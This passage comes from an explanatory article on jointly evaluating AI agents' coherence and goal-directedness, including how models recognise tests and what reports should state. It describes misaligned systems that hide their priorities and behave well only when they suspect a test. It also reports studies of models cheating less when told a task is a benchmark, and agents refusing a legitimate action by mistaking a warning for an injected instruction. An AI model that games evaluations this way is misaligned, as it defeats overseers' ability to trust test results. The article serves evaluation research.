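Coherence lets an evaluator predict a model's behaviour on a fourth task from the first three, but it also means that any fault in the model's priorities will carry over to that task. Suppose the company runs 900 jobs, 300 of each kind, and the copy always takes ten minutes. If each model always acts according to its T, coherence makes Q the safest of the three, because it loses no readings, and R the most destructive, because it loses them in all 900 jobs. P loses them in the 300 budget jobs.

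R's fault is also the easiest to detect. An evaluator who tested only one kind of job would always find it, but would find P's fault only if that job happened to be the budget. A developer could then reject or retrain R before anyone used it, while P might pass the evaluation and lose its first batch of readings months later.

This advantage disappears if a system hides its priorities. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned objectives may look competent and even helpful, because behaving well helps it achieve them. If R made the copy whenever it suspected a test, it would pass every time, and the developer would release it with the best record of the three models even though it was the worst.

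Training a model to be more coherent can leave it with different priorities. It could close P's spread by bringing all three delays to either 30 minutes or 3 minutes. An evaluator should therefore recheck the priorities after training, as well as the spread.

### Do the two scores rise together?

How often each combination occurs depends partly on whether coherent models also tend to be goal-directed. No published study seems to measure both properties on the same models and report the correlation. Jaipersaud and Creager used tasks in which pursuing an assigned goal conflicted with avoiding a harm, but they tested one model and didn't compare its effort with its ability. Yamin and colleagues scored how consistently each model followed its apparent priorities, but they didn't measure effort.

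GPT-4o has been tested for both coherence and goal-directedness, though possibly in different versions. Mazeika and colleagues found that its choices fitted a single ranking very well, but Everitt and colleagues found that it performed well below its abilities when it had to plan and build two towers. Results from one model can't establish a correlation, but they are a reason not to infer one score from the other.

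In *AI Revealed Preferences*, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences and tended to write longer essays, a crude sign of effort. These results don't establish that coherence and effort are correlated. The reported correlations with capability have sizes of 0.67 for coherence and 0.43 for essay length. If both held across the same 20 models, the correlation between coherence and essay length could be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.96.

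A proper study would need many models, because with only eight, as in the block experiments, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20, it has to exceed 0.44. The study should also compare models of similar capability, since capability might raise both scores without any direct link between them.

### When the system recognises the test

All these predictions assume that the system behaves in real use as it did in testing, but many models can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

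Models may come to recognise evaluations more often as a by-product of ordinary training. OpenAI found that o3 and its successors reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen as capabilities training continued.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested will miss much of its evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six open models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model recognised the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one.

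Recognition matters to a joint evaluation only if it changes what the system does, and estimates of that effect vary enormously.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, told that its task belongs to a benchmark | Cheating falls from 34% to 7% of runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1, told the same | Cheating falls from 57% to 53% |
| Six OpenAI models, test compared with similar real use | Respect for warnings is 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test |
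| Ten mostly older models, told that their answers may or may not be monitored | Rule-following differs by about 5 to 50 points |

The first two rows come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which added one line to a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the two successive models differed greatly, so an old result about recognition may not apply to a new model.

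In the third row, the models behaved worse in the test than in real use. Infobae reports that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Models said in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that the test cases and real cases were only roughly matched.

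The warning about the failing disk could cause the same mistake. An agent that took the warning for a planted instruction would refuse to make the copy, and its T would drop sharply even though it still valued the readings the same way.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

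Other results suggest smaller effects. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested. This made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

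Developers don't always report how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition that it was being evaluated to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

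Recognising a test can distort the spread in either direction. Suppose an agent accepts 30 minutes of delay at work but 90 when it suspects a test. If it recognises all three tasks as tests, it accepts 90 minutes each time and looks perfectly coherent, but the measured exchange rate is three times its real one. If it recognises only one, it shows a threefold spread that it would not show at work. Its goal-directedness score may also be too high if it tries harder when it thinks it is being graded.

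An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*, a news report on the monitoring experiment in the last row of the table, says that about a quarter of the structural variation depended on which model was paired with which value. A model that behaves steadily when the issue is empathy may shift when the issue is autonomy.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether a model recognises a test depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. The evaluator should therefore start with a job that somebody would want done, and only then add convincing names and file histories. The scenarios should also vary. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, all of which the model had recognised,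 according to an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

The evaluator can also run every task with and without a line saying that it is a test, then report both scores under each condition. If the scores barely change, recognition of the test probably doesn't explain the result, though a model that had already recognised the test might not react to being told. Records from real use are a stronger check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. Sometimes the test can't support a score. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

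### Runs, averages and the choice of tasks

Too few runs will make a coherent system look incoherent. Suppose an agent's true T is 30 minutes in every task, but each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 2-fold with three tasks and 2.6-fold with five. Quadrupling the number of runs would reduce the three-task figure to about 1.4-fold. Even that is more than Q's 1.2-fold spread, so an evaluator would need very precise estimates to report a spread as small as Q's.

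Everitt and colleagues put 95% confidence intervals around their goal-directedness scores by *bootstrapping*, recalculating each score many times from random redraws of the data. The same method works for T and the spread. They also left out runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. In a joint evaluation, those may be the runs where the agent got stuck on the trade-off, so the evaluation should report how many there were.

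Combining different kinds of coherence in one number can hide the most important fault. Suppose a model scores 0.99 for avoiding preference cycles, 0.96 for giving the same answer on repeated runs and 0.03 for keeping the same exchange rates across tasks. Its average is 0.66, the same as that of a model that scores 0.66 on all three. But the first model is reliable within a task and unreliable across tasks, while the second is mediocre on every measure. Including goal-directedness in the average would be worse, because high goal-directedness would raise the score even though it can make a coherence fault more dangerous.

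An evaluator who chooses tasks after seeing the results can produce almost any spread. Leaving out the budget task would cut P's spread from 30-fold to 3-fold, though leaving out the pump records would not change it. The evaluator should fix the tasks, the trade-off and the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results. An evaluator who finds a better trade-off in early results can use them to design a second set of tasks, but should report the spread from that set alone.

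### What a report should state

- The exact model version, prompt, tools and reasoning setting.
- The goal in each task, and how the evaluator measured the abilities it requires.
- The goal-directedness score for each task, with its interval.
- Which kind of coherence the evaluation measured, with the exchange rate in each task as well as the spread.
- The number of runs, including those that the agent didn't finish and those in which it never reached the trade-off.
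- When the evaluator chose the tasks, and which differences between them could justify a different choice.
- How often the system appeared to recognise the test, what it thought the test was for, and how both scores changed when the prompt said it was a test.
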